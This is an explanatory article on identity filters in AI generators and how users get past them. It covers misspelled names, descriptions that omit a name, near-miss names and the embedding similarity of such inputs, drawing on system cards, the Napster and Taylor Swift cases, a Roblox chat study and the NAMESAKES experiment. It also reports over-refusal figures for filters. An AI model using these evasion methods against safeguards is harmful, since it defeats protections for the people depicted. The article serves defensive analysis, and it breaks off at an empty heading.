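# How filters on named people and characters are evaded, and which defences hold

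## What an identity filter is and where it can act

An identity filter is a safeguard meant to stop an AI system from depicting or discussing a particular person or character. Companies that offer image, video and text generators use these filters against faked photographs of politicians, sexual images of people who never agreed to them, and unlicensed copies of film characters. A prompt filter checks the user's request before the system generates anything, and an output filter checks the result before the user sees it. The simplest prompt filter is a blocklist, which refuses any request that contains a listed word or name. Users get past these safeguards by misspelling a name, describing the person or character instead, or supplying some other input that the generator treats much like the name.

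### Name, person and likeness

An identity filter can block a name, a person or a likeness. The name is a string of text, the person is whoever the request is about, however it is worded, and the likeness is what the output shows. The three occur together in ordinary requests, so it is easy to build a filter for one and assume it covers the others.

A prompt can name a character, a user can mean the character, and an image can show the character, each without the other two. Suppose a film series has a one-eyed lighthouse keeper called Tobin Quell, who wears a brass diving helmet. If a user wants a birthday card for a nephew also called Tobin Quell, a blocklist refuses the request, although the user does not mean the character and a card with a cake on it does not show him. If someone asks for the hero of the lighthouse films, but the generator's training data held hardly any pictures of Quell,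 the generator draws an ordinary sailor. That user meant Quell, but the prompt did not name him and the image does not show him. If a user who has never heard of the films asks for an old man in a diving helmet beside a lighthouse, and nearly every such picture in the training data showed Quell, the generator may well draw him.

Something like the last case happens in practice. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of the image generator sometimes produced public figures whom the user had not named, in some cases from prompts that mentioned only a type of celebrity. OpenAI's testers could also cause this deliberately with keywords that hinted at a person. Indirect anchoring is the deliberate version, in which a user gets a known character or person from keywords or a description that omits the name.

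### The path of a request

Commercial systems differ in detail, but an image request typically passes through a prompt check, a rewriting step, a text encoder, the generator and an output check.

The prompt check examines the user's words and, where the service accepts uploads, the user's pictures. It may be a blocklist, a classifier (a model trained to sort requests into permitted and forbidden), or a general language model instructed to apply a policy. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI combined all three: ChatGPT could decline to pass a request on, a classifier flagged messages, and blocklists matched particular strings. Unlike a blocklist, a language model can often tell the nephew from the lighthouse keeper because it interprets the whole sentence, provided that its training covered the films. But any prompt filter can only predict whether the picture will resemble a particular person or character,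 because the picture has not been generated yet.

Prompt rewriting replaces the user's prompt with a new one. ChatGPT expanded short requests into detailed ones for DALL·E 3, and OpenAI used the same step to remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects generically. "Tobin Quell" might become "an elderly lighthouse keeper". Even without the name, the rest of the request can be enough to produce the likeness. OpenAI published examples from the early system in which the public figure appeared even though a description had replaced the name.

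The text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that the generator can use. An embedding represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose "Tobin Quell" is (0.9, 0.1), a description of him is (0.8, 0.2) and "a tax return" is (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching entries, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The name and the description score 0.99, while the name and the tax return score 0.22.

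From this point on the generator works with the numbers and not with the letters, and a good deal of the trouble with blocklists starts here. Two texts without a word in common can have almost the same embedding. A check at this stage could compare embeddings instead of spellings, which brings it closer to what the generator will act on, though still not to the result. (Not every system has a separate encoder. The image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 is part of the GPT-4o model itself, which reads the text and produces the image.)

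The generator then makes the picture using associations it learned in training, not rules about particular people. A safeguard at this stage has to alter those associations. Concept erasure aims to do this by changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, character or style.

Only the output check examines the generated likeness itself, so it can catch Quell however the user phrased the request and whether or not they intended the resemblance. It needs a way to identify who is in the picture, either face recognition or a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can answer questions about an image. Video also has a soundtrack to check. For OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists checks on frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. A transcript doesn't record how a voice sounds, so a check on the transcript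 alone could not recognise an imitated voice.

Providers often apply the same rule at both ends of this path. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers one of the company's image generators, lists a "Celebrity" category for photorealistic depictions of famous people, with one error code for a blocked prompt and another for a blocked image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the company's current checks. A language model first checks the request against policy, then a second model, which handles both text and images, examines everything that goes into the generator and afterwards the finished image.

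### Measuring success and failure

The attack success rate is the share of test requests that pass the filters and yield the forbidden result. If a tester sends 100 disguised requests for Quell, 60 get through, and 15 of the resulting pictures recognisably show him, the attack success rate is 15 per cent. Counting every unblocked request would instead give 60 per cent.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter wrongly blocks. Because forbidden items are rare, even a filter with a low rate can block more harmless items than forbidden ones. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, public figures appeared in fewer than 2.6 per cent of images. At that rate, 1,000 images include at most 26 of public figures. A filter with a false positive rate of 5 per cent would wrongly block about 49 of the other 974, nearly twice as many as it could correctly block.

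Adding a filter usually stops more forbidden images but also refuses more permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives figures for thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, forbidden images got through in 4.5 per cent of tests, and the system refused 5.9 per cent of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, forbidden images got through in only 2.9 per cent of tests, but refusals of permitted requests rose to 14.4 per cent. These figures cover all of OpenAI's content rules, so they do not measure identity filtering separately. The Sora 2 card reports separately on nudity that uses someone's likeness, but not on likeness alone.

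When several filters run in series, it also helps to know what each one adds. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a sensible way to measure this for the April 2026 version of the company's image generator. OpenAI took the images its graders had judged to break the rules, determined whether the prompt check or the image check would have stopped each one, and separately counted those that only the prompt check would have caught.

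### Why identity is a different problem from nudity or gore

A rule against gore covers a kind of picture, largely regardless of whose wound it shows, but a rule about Tobin Quell covers one individual. An otherwise identical picture of someone else on the same lighthouse steps is harmless.

Identity filters are harder to evade in one respect than filters on violent or sexual content. OpenAI's testers found that "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden thing, could defeat filters on violent or sexual content. For example, a liquid of the right colour can pass for blood. A substitute for a person's name must differ enough from the name to get past the prompt filter and still lead the generator to that person's face. If the picture shows a vaguely similar stranger, the attack has failed even though the request got past the filter. Any measured success rate therefore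 depends on a human or automatic judgement that the person is recognisable, and judges can disagree about a partial resemblance.

An identity filter is also harder to build than a filter for sexual imagery. OpenAI could train a single classifier to catch sexual imagery in DALL·E 3's output, whoever it showed, and improve it with a set of 100,000 sexual and 100,000 other images. An identity filter needs some reference for each person it protects, and the list has no natural end. Private individuals are mostly absent from it. They are usually absent from the generator's training data as well, or too rare there for a name to reproduce their likeness, so their likeness tends to enter through an uploaded photograph, which a list of names can't catch.

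An image's pixels also don't show whether the person depicted gave permission, so two images of an actor can be identical even though the actor agreed to only one of them.

### What the rules forbid

A filter can fail only against a rule, and the rules on real people have changed several times, even within one company.

In October 2023, OpenAI wanted DALL·E 3 to produce no images of public figures. After the early trial, the company added refusals by ChatGPT, a longer blocklist and an output classifier to remove public figures from finished images. Under that rule, any recognisable politician in the output is a failure, even if the image is flattering.

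In March 2025, with GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI stopped blocking images of adults merely because they were public figures, and let them opt out instead. It still aimed to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, along with sexual, violent and hateful material. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that the staff of an AI laboratory should not decide what other people may create. A picture of a senator at a desk, which would have counted as a filter failure in 2023, was now permitted unless the senator had opted out. However, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) prohibits users from editing an image of any real individual without explicit consent.

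OpenAI reversed the default again with Sora 2. At the launch on 30 September 2025, it ruled out text-to-video generation of public figures and said it would block real people in general, except users who had consented through a feature called cameo. Fake videos of dead celebrities and of the actor Bryan Cranston still circulated soon afterwards. In October, after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, the company paused depictions of King and said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reports. In a joint statement with Hollywood figures, it also promised stronger guardrails on voice and likeness for anyone who had not opted in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*.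 OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

OpenAI currently restricts some uses of a person's likeness rather than banning them all. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also prohibit impersonation and non-consensual intimate content. On a natural reading, an obvious cartoon of a president is acceptable and a convincing fake photograph is not. It is unclear whether public figures can still opt out, because the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes the safeguards at some length but does not mention an opt-out.

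Google's written policy and its filters apply different tests. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive, and allows exceptions for artistic or educational purposes. The "Celebrity" filter in the company's developer tools has no test for intent, so a clearly labelled photorealistic satire could satisfy the policy and still trigger the filter. Google's documentation for its video generator Veo mentions an allowlist for approved projects, but approval is evidently not automatic. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, the developer Xerost reported that a Google video model rejected a reference photograph of an artist who, by the developer's account, had signed a licence for this use. The filter correctly enforced a ban on showing celebrities, but the result would be a false positive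 under a rule based on consent.

Some products avoid the difficulty by recording consent in advance, as Sora's cameos did. Google ties its personal avatars to the account holder's own likeness. People depicted by someone else without their consent can complain to Google through a form that includes a selfie check. Google may then act against the account of the user who made the image, but by then the image already exists.

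SpaceXSI (2026), the maker of the chatbot Grok, has the most permissive of these rules. Its August 2026 policy prohibits deceptive impersonation, pornographic or defamatory depictions, and undressing real people or placing them in sexual contexts, but it has no general ban on naming or showing a real person. The company, then called xAI, did not block edits that put real people into revealing clothing until January 2026, after widespread criticism, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

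All these rules concern persons or likenesses, but a few rules concern the name itself. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars contributors of AI-generated work from putting the names of known people or fictional characters in prompts, titles or keywords. String matching suits that rule well, but it suits OpenAI's present rule badly because many requests that name a president would deceive nobody.

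### Requests only, or the weights as well

Most users of a commercial generator can only send requests. The filters run on the provider's computers, and the user receives an image or a refusal. Depending on the developer's settings, Google's tools also return a code that shows whether the prompt or the image caused the block. Repeated attempts leave a record, and OpenAI and SpaceXSI both reserve the right to suspend users who circumvent their safeguards.

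The prompt check, the rewriting step and the output check are separate programs around the generator. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the generator on their own computer without them. They therefore don't need to misspell a name to get past a blocklist, as a user of a hosted service might. They can also inspect the embedding of any text, or give the generator an embedding that corresponds to no text. Of the safeguards described above, only concept erasure is part of the weights, and further training may undo it.

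## Misspelled names and lists of blocked words

When a hosted generator refuses a request for containing a listed name, the user's easiest next step is to try a different spelling. This works if the blocklist's text comparison misses the new spelling and the generator still connects it with the person.

### Exact matching and normalisation

The simplest filter looks up each word or run of words from the request in a blocklist and catches only exact matches. With a suitable data structure, a lookup takes about as long for a million names as for a hundred. But if the list contains only "Tobin Quell", requests with "TOBIN QUELL" or "Tobin-Quell" pass, because the capitals and the hyphen make them different strings.

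Most filters therefore normalise the text, converting it to a standard form before comparing it. They typically put everything in lower case, strip accents and punctuation, and collapse repeated spaces. They can also replace look-alike characters, such as digits that stand in for letters or letters from another alphabet that resemble Latin ones. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital text, publishes a table of look-alike characters.

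Each step removes a distinction that sometimes matters. Once the text is in lower case, a list that contains the surname "Quell" on its own also blocks a request for a picture of firefighters trying to quell a blaze. Some filters remove all spaces to catch names typed with gaps, then search for the name anywhere in the remaining text. A filter that does this to protect a character called Ana Lem also blocks "banana lemonade".

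### Edit distance

Normalisation undoes only the changes its designers thought of. To catch ordinary misspellings, a filter needs approximate matching, which looks for strings that are close enough to one on the list. The usual measure of closeness is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another.

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) pairs "Jodie Foster" with "Jolie Fuster", an invented name chosen for its small Levenshtein distance from the original. This distance is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. Here it is 2, because "l" replaces "d" and "u" replaces "o".

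A program finds the smallest number by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other. Turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. Every other cell follows from three neighbours:

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

The first option deletes a letter, the second inserts one, and the third pairs the two current letters, at a cost c of 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. For the first names the table looks like this, with the answer in the bottom right corner:

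| | (empty) | J | o | l | i | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| J | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| d | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| i | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Swapping two neighbouring letters is one of the most common typing errors, and it counts as two edits on this measure. "Tboin" is therefore as far from "Tobin" as "Jolie Fuster" is from "Jodie Foster". Some filters use a variant that counts a swap as one edit.

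Other misspellings change several letters of a name but preserve its sound. Phonetic matching catches some of them by reducing each name to a code for its pronunciation. Soundex, an early scheme for indexing English surnames, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels along with h, w and y, and gives similar consonants the same digit. "Foster" and "Fuster" both become F236, but "Jodie" becomes J300 and "Jolie" J400, so a filter for "Jodie Foster" that requires both the first name and surname to match would let "Jolie Fuster" through. Because Soundex always keeps the first letter, it also misses "Kwell" for "Quell", which English speakers would pronounce alike.

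### The price of tolerance

A rule that blocks everything within one edit of "Chris Pine" also blocks "Chris Pike". Pine is the actor who plays Captain Kirk in the recent Star Trek films, and Christopher Pike is another captain in them, so the rule would block harmless fan art of Pike. Soundex gives Pine (P500) and Pike (P200) different codes, but it gives Penn the same code as Pine, so a phonetic rule would block the late actor Chris Penn instead. If the list contained only the surname, allowing one edit would also block "wine", "line", "fine" and "pipe".

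Short names are affected most because a single edit changes a larger part of them, so many filters permit more edits for longer names. Even for a name of moderate length, the number of blocked strings rises steeply with the number of edits permitted. For example, "chrispine", written without its space, has nine letters. Someone can delete any of the nine, replace any of them with one of 25 others (225 strings), or insert a letter (251 different strings). That makes 485 strings within one edit of the name, and roughly 100,000 within two.

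Nearly all of those strings are gibberish that nobody would type, so the more useful measure is how often a harmless name falls within the permitted distance of a listed one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 1 in 100,000 for any one entry on the list. If collisions are independent, the chance that a harmless name collides with at least one of L entries is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^L. For 100 entries that is 0.1 per cent, and for 10,000 entries it is 9.5 per cent. If a looser rule makes each collision ten times as likely, the longer list blocks 63 per cent of harmless names. Real names cluster around popular first names and surnames, so the true rates would differ, but a longer list and a larger permitted distance both raise them.

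### Napster's file names

The music-sharing service Napster ran into most of these problems in 2001. Its central index listed songs under whatever file names users gave them. In March, a US court ordered it to block songs that record companies had identified, and to allow for reasonable variations in the spelling of artists' names and song titles.

In a compliance report that April, Napster (2001) told the court it was blocking about 1.7 million file names and 311,504 pairs of artist and title. Users had responded by adding digits to words, inserting extra words and misspelling names. Napster changed its normalisation to split off the digits and ignore certain symbols, and it added about 142,000 variant spellings to its list. Although a blocklist is cheap to run, this one was expensive to maintain. Napster hired 15 people to find and enter variants, put about 30 per cent of its workforce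 on the task, and paid $750,000 for six months' access to another company's database of misspellings.

Napster also described overblocking. It did not block by artist or title alone, because blocking the band Slaughter would have blocked every file name containing that word. It required a match on both, but part of each was enough, so "Jimi" together with "Purple" would block "Purple Haze". Napster estimated that about a tenth of the roughly eight million file names from one group of record companies were attached to the wrong song. It said it had potentially blocked hundreds of thousands of works in which those companies had no rights, including music by artists who had agreed to the sharing. Napster had an interest in making the companies' demands look unreasonable, so these figures may be too high.

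The record companies wanted Napster to check the music itself. They proposed, among other things, comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's exact contents. But a small change to a file defeats a checksum match, just as a small change to a name defeats an exact name match. Metallica had submitted 470,846 different checksums for about 96 songs, nearly 5,000 per song, because each new copy made from a CD could produce a new code. Audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording by how it sounds, would tolerate such differences. Napster objected that the technology was new and probably too slow, and that its databases covered only a small fraction of commonly played songs.

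Within months Napster had installed a fingerprinting filter anyway. Judge Robert Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, wrote for the appeals court that the text filter had stopped much of the sharing but had "proved to be vulnerable to user-defined variations in file names". The new filter did not depend on file names, so renaming a file no longer helped. It still made the ordinary errors of a recognition system and missed some listed songs. The lower court wanted infringement brought "down to zero" and kept the file-transfer service shut.

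### Why the generator can still draw the person

On Napster, people read the altered file name and recognised the song. With an image generator, the text encoder has to link the misspelled name to the person or character, and it often can because it does not need whole words to be spelled correctly.

CLIP is a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion use its text encoder. The encoder first splits a prompt into subwords, fragments that range from single characters to whole words, so it can represent any misspelled name as a different series of fragments, often including some from the correct name. If the encoder splits "Tobin Quell" into "tob", "in" and "quell", an extra letter at the end may add a fourth fragment and leave the first three in place. Training probably also helps the models connect misspellings to the right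 person. They learn from captions collected on the web, where people misspell famous names beneath the right photographs, and a common enough misspelling becomes another label for the same face. It is hard to know how much this helps with a particular name without searching the training data.

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how much small changes in wording affect what CLIP retrieves. They ran 190 search queries against about a million video frames, then altered the queries and compared the rankings. Typing errors and swapped characters left the rankings relatively similar, while synonyms and paraphrases changed them far more. This suggests that a misspelled name could get past an exact blocklist and still have much the same effect on CLIP. The evidence is indirect because the queries described places, objects and actions. If "bicycle" is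 misspelled, the rest of the query can still suggest a bicycle, but a name may be the only indication of who should appear.

Some typos do make CLIP misread a text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested it on sorting news texts by topic, after changing the one character in each text that their search found most damaging. Standard CLIP then sorted only 44.5 per cent correctly. They also cite earlier work in which changing a character turned one word into another, and the generator drew a different object. Someone evading a blocklist needs a misspelling that leaves the embedding nearly unchanged, so the 44.5 per cent figure doesn't indicate how often evasion would fail.

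The same researchers trained a more robust encoder by teaching it to give a text with one altered character almost the same embedding as the original. Accuracy on the news texts rose to 63.3 per cent, and image generators that used the new encoder produced better pictures from prompts with typos. But if a provider adopted such an encoder and kept a blocklist that matches only exact spellings, more of the misspelled names that pass the list would produce the likeness.

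A blocklist and a generator can each recognise a name despite some misspellings, but seldom exactly the same ones. The filter leaks when the list misses a misspelling that the generator can still use, and it refuses needlessly when the list blocks a string for which the generator would have drawn someone else. A two-edit rule would needlessly block "Jolie Fuster", for example, because Alper and colleagues built such names so that a generator would not recognise them. No choice of edit distance removes both kinds of error, because the letters alone do not determine which face the generator will draw.

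### The Microsoft Designer images

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One stayed up for 17 hours and had more than 45 million views, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024). CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced the images to a 4chan forum where users had made a game of getting past image generators' filters.

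404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* connected the Swift images to a group that was using Microsoft Designer, a free tool built on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Users had been able to get past Designer's filters with slightly misspelled celebrity names or descriptions that avoided sexual terms. Neither method worked after Microsoft updated the tool, according to 404 Media's findings as reported in VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*. Microsoft told VentureBeat that it had strengthened its existing safety systems and was still investigating, but it did not describe the changes. It may have added spellings to a list, loosened the matching or added a different check. The reports also do not establish whether anyone used a misspelled name to make the Swift images.

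### Altered spelling in Roblox chat

News reports show that misspelling can work, but they reveal little about how people arrive at it. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) gives more detail. Roblox is an online gaming platform, popular with children, whose chat filter replaces forbidden text with hash marks. The researchers recorded 336 hours of chat on public servers of four games in 2024 and 2025, then used character-recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages sent by 105,214 users. The filter had masked text in 88,273 of the messages, about 4 per cent.

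To study evasion, the researchers sampled users with at least seven masked messages, across games and levels of masking, and read until new cases stopped revealing new techniques. That took 94 users and 12,612 messages. Typically, after the filter masked a word, the user sent it again with letters added, dropped or respelled by sound, or with the spacing changed. Others replaced letters with digits or symbols. The most common technique was splitting the forbidden text over several messages. A filter that checks each message separately would miss this, however well it recognised misspellings. The hash marks that replaced masked words helped these users by showing which attempt had failed. In the case closest to a blocked name, the filter hid every mention of a rival app, and a user tried an abbreviation, remarked on the masking, and finally sent the name in pieces.

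The study gives no success rate for any technique, and it can't show how common evasion is among players generally, because the researchers chose users whose messages the filter had often masked. Some of the altered spellings may also be accidental. Kaushik and Hasan note that many players are young and spell badly, and the character recognition added more errors. Roblox's filter also did more than check words against a list. It sometimes masked whole phrases, which the researchers take as a sign that it used context.

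Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) confirms this. According to the company, its filter originally combined rules with small specialised models, which were very good at finding listed words but poor at finding terms that keep changing. In March 2026, after the recordings, it began sending cases that the small models could not classify with confidence to much larger models. Roblox says the combined system detects letters replaced by numbers or symbols better than before, and cut missed cases of people sharing or requesting personal information by a factor of 20. It gives no separate figure for altered spelling.

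### What a blocklist is good for

Kaushik and Hasan recommend that Roblox use more string matching. They think approximate matching with a regularly updated list of slang and code words might catch spelling variants better than a language model does, in less time and with less computing power. They suggest Roblox could then use language models mainly for serious cases such as grooming. They did not test the proposal, but it fits what Roblox reports about its small models and listed words.

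A provider can add a name to a list in minutes, whereas retraining a classifier takes longer. Roblox uses its rules to block new kinds of content soon after a news event, and OpenAI apparently did something similar with the few names it hard-coded into ChatGPT. A list is also easy to audit. If it wrongly blocks a request for a birthday card, an engineer can find the entry responsible, count how often it has matched, and delete or narrow it. The reasons for a classifier's refusal are much harder to trace.

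Most people who type a famous name spell it correctly, or try to. The record companies had found over 70 per cent of their songs on Napster by searching for the actual artist and title. Napster reported that its improved filter cut that figure to zero, and that the number of songs the average user offered had fallen by more than half in under three weeks. These are the company's own figures, from the same months in which the court found its filtering inadequate. Both findings can be true, because the filter stopped people who searched for the correct names but failed against those who renamed files.

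It would make sense to treat exact and near matches to a list of people differently. An exact match can trigger an immediate refusal if the rules forbid any depiction of the person. A near match is weaker evidence, so the provider could pass it to a slower model, much as Roblox does with uncertain cases. The fan's request for "Chris Pike" would then go through a second check, and the fan would still get the picture.

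## Near-miss names and neighbours in embedding space

An altered spelling that gets past a blocklist doesn't always produce an image of the blocked person. Suppose the list contains "Tobin Quell". If a user types "Tobin Quel" and the generator still draws Quell, the filter has missed a typo. If the user types "Robin Quill", the generator may draw someone else. "Robin Quill" would then be a near-miss name, a different name spelled almost like a blocked one.

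The user's intention doesn't affect the result. Someone who types "Robin Quill" hoping for the lighthouse keeper still gets a stranger, and a real Mr Quel who asks for a portrait of himself may get a man in a diving helmet.

### Close in spelling, close in embedding

Edit distance counts changed letters, whereas cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

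A small edit distance does not guarantee a high cosine similarity. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for the character changes that most reduced the similarity between captions of ordinary photographs and their altered versions, excluding changes that created a new English word. Changing two characters made the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draw completely different pictures for two of the five captions they show. Such changes can also move a text closer to a chosen text in embedding space. In 1,000 image searches with a standard CLIP model, changing two characters to bring the query closer to an unrelated text reduced the share of searches that ranked the right photograph first from 49 to 31 per cent.

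Two texts can also have similar embeddings while sharing few words. The same researchers tried to reconstruct 100 captions from their CLIP embeddings. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original captions but contained only 34 per cent of the originals' words.

These results come from deliberate searches, and ordinary typing errors have less effect. Tran and Rossetto found that the further an altered query moved in embedding space, the more its search results changed. But changes to capitals and punctuation had a surprisingly large effect given how little they moved the embedding. Even a full stop at the end of a query could alter the results. An encoder trained on altered characters and another built on a large language model were more stable, though neither was immune. A high similarity score therefore makes the same output likely but does not guarantee it.

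### A threshold that cannot work

An embedding filter could block every request whose cosine similarity to a blocked name exceeds a threshold. The invented two-number embeddings below show how this can fail. The "innocent namesake" is the request from the birthday-card example, which contains the blocked name but is about the nephew.

| Request | Embedding | Similarity to the blocked name |
|---|---|---|
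| Blocked name | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Typo | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 |
| Innocent namesake | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| Description without the name | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.71 |

The blocked name is (1, 0), so its similarity to another embedding is that embedding's first entry divided by its length. The typo's similarity is 0.9 / √(0.81 + 0.09), or about 0.95. The namesake's is 0.80, because its embedding has length 1. The description's is 0.7 / √(0.49 + 0.49) = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

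A similarity threshold of 0.9 works well for the typo and the namesake, but it misses the description. Lowering it to 0.7 catches the description but also blocks the nephew's card. No threshold can catch the description and allow the card, because the harmless card request is closer to the name than the harmful description is.

The provider could add the description's embedding to the blocked list. In this example that would make the filter worse, because the namesake and the description have a similarity of 0.99. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two dimensions. In a real embedding, with hundreds of dimensions, the two requests may differ from the name in different directions. A classifier trained on examples of both could use that difference, which a single similarity score discards.

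### The NAMESAKES experiment

NAMESAKES offers the most direct evidence of how generators respond to near-miss names. Alper and colleagues wanted to determine whether a generator has learned a person's face when they have neither a photograph of that person nor access to the training data. For comparison, they needed names that the generator had probably not learned.

They started from about 190,000 people with structured entries in the English Wikipedia and used page views to measure fame. A random sample would have been mostly obscure people, so they sampled evenly across levels of fame (on a logarithmic scale) and kept entries with a freely licensed photograph in which software could detect a face. That left 1,269 public figures.

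They altered each real name by replacing every part of it with the closest match by edit distance. The replacements came from the names in those Wikipedia entries and had to start with the same letter, and ties were broken at random. "Idris Elba" became "Idrus Elga", and "Katie Holmes" became "Kathie Holes". None of the altered names matched anyone among the 190,000, although some may belong to people outside that list.

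The researchers then requested four pictures for each real and altered name from each of four models: SDXL-Base, SDXL-Turbo, Flux1-Dev and Flux1-Schnell. Turbo and Schnell are faster versions that need fewer steps to make an image. A face-recognition model turned each generated face into an embedding of length 1, so multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding the products gives their cosine similarity.

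From these embeddings they computed two measures, which they call probes. Dispersion is the spread of the faces generated for one name. If e₁ to eₖ are the embeddings of k faces, ē is their average and vertical bars stand for length, then

δ = (1/k) × (|e₁ − ē|² + … + |eₖ − ē|²)

A generator that has learned the person's face should produce much the same face each time, so δ should be low. Because every embedding has length 1, the formula simplifies to δ = (1 − 1/k)(1 − c), where c is the average cosine similarity between pairs of faces in the set. With four images (k = 4), δ is 0 if the faces are identical and 0.75 if their average similarity is zero.

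The other probe, centroid similarity, compares names with one another. Let ê be the average ē rescaled to length 1. Then

s = the largest value of ê · ê′ over all other names

where ê′ is the corresponding average for another name. Given an unfamiliar name, a generator tends to fall back on a generic face that fits the gender, age or ethnicity the name suggests. Many names share such a face, so s should be high for them and lower for a person whose face the generator has learned.

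To check the probes, the researchers measured how closely the faces generated for each real name matched the person's Wikipedia photograph. Together the probes explained 58 per cent of the variation in resemblance for SDXL-Base, and between 33 and 44 per cent for the other models. The resemblance score is imperfect. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.56 for 100 celebrities, and agreement was much stronger for White faces (0.74) than for Black (0.44) or Asian (0.36) ones.

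### How well the probes separated the names

Alper and colleagues trained a simple classifier to combine the two probes into one score, then tested it on names it had not been trained on. They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real name scores higher than a randomly chosen altered one.

Suppose three real names score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three altered names score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The real name scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

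| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth, the AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The probes therefore could not reliably distinguish obscure real names from altered ones, as one would expect if the generator had learned neither. With famous people, the real name usually produced a consistent, distinctive face and the altered name did not. Most plausibly, altered names tend to yield invented faces, even when only a letter or two in each part of the name has changed.

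Some of the separation may arise because an altered name can suggest a different gender or ethnicity from the original, which the researchers did not control for. They did compare the altered names with 100 names that matched no celebrity, made by shuffling first names and surnames. On SDXL-Base, dispersion was slightly higher for the altered names (0.58 against 0.55), so the generator drew them no more consistently than the shuffled names. Their centroid similarity was slightly lower (0.54 against 0.56), which could mean their faces were more distinctive. But both differences are small, and averages of more scattered faces are noisier, which could explain the lower similarity.

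The study did not test evasion, since it used no filter and neither probe checks whether the faces for "Jolie Fuster" look like Jodie Foster. But the AUC does limit how often altered names can have worked as well as the real ones. If a share q of them had produced scores like those of real names, the scores would have separated that share from real names no better than chance, and the AUC could be at most 1 − q/2. For the more famous half on SDXL-Base, this means q is at most about a tenth. On SDXL-Turbo, it could be as high as a third.

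Neither figure is an attack success rate. The researchers made one altered name per person and changed every part of it, often to another name that real people have. Someone trying to evade a blocklist might change less and could try again after a failure. Because they need only one spelling that works, they could succeed even if the average success rate is low.

The models also differed on correctly spelled names. For the actor Casey Wilson, both SDXL models drew faces with a similarity above 0.37 to her photograph, while both Flux models stayed below 0.07 and drew generic strangers. Putting Wilson's name on a blocklist would therefore prevent a likeness on one generator and, on the other, mostly refuse pictures of nobody in particular. (All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer generators may know more faces.)

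### Made-up words

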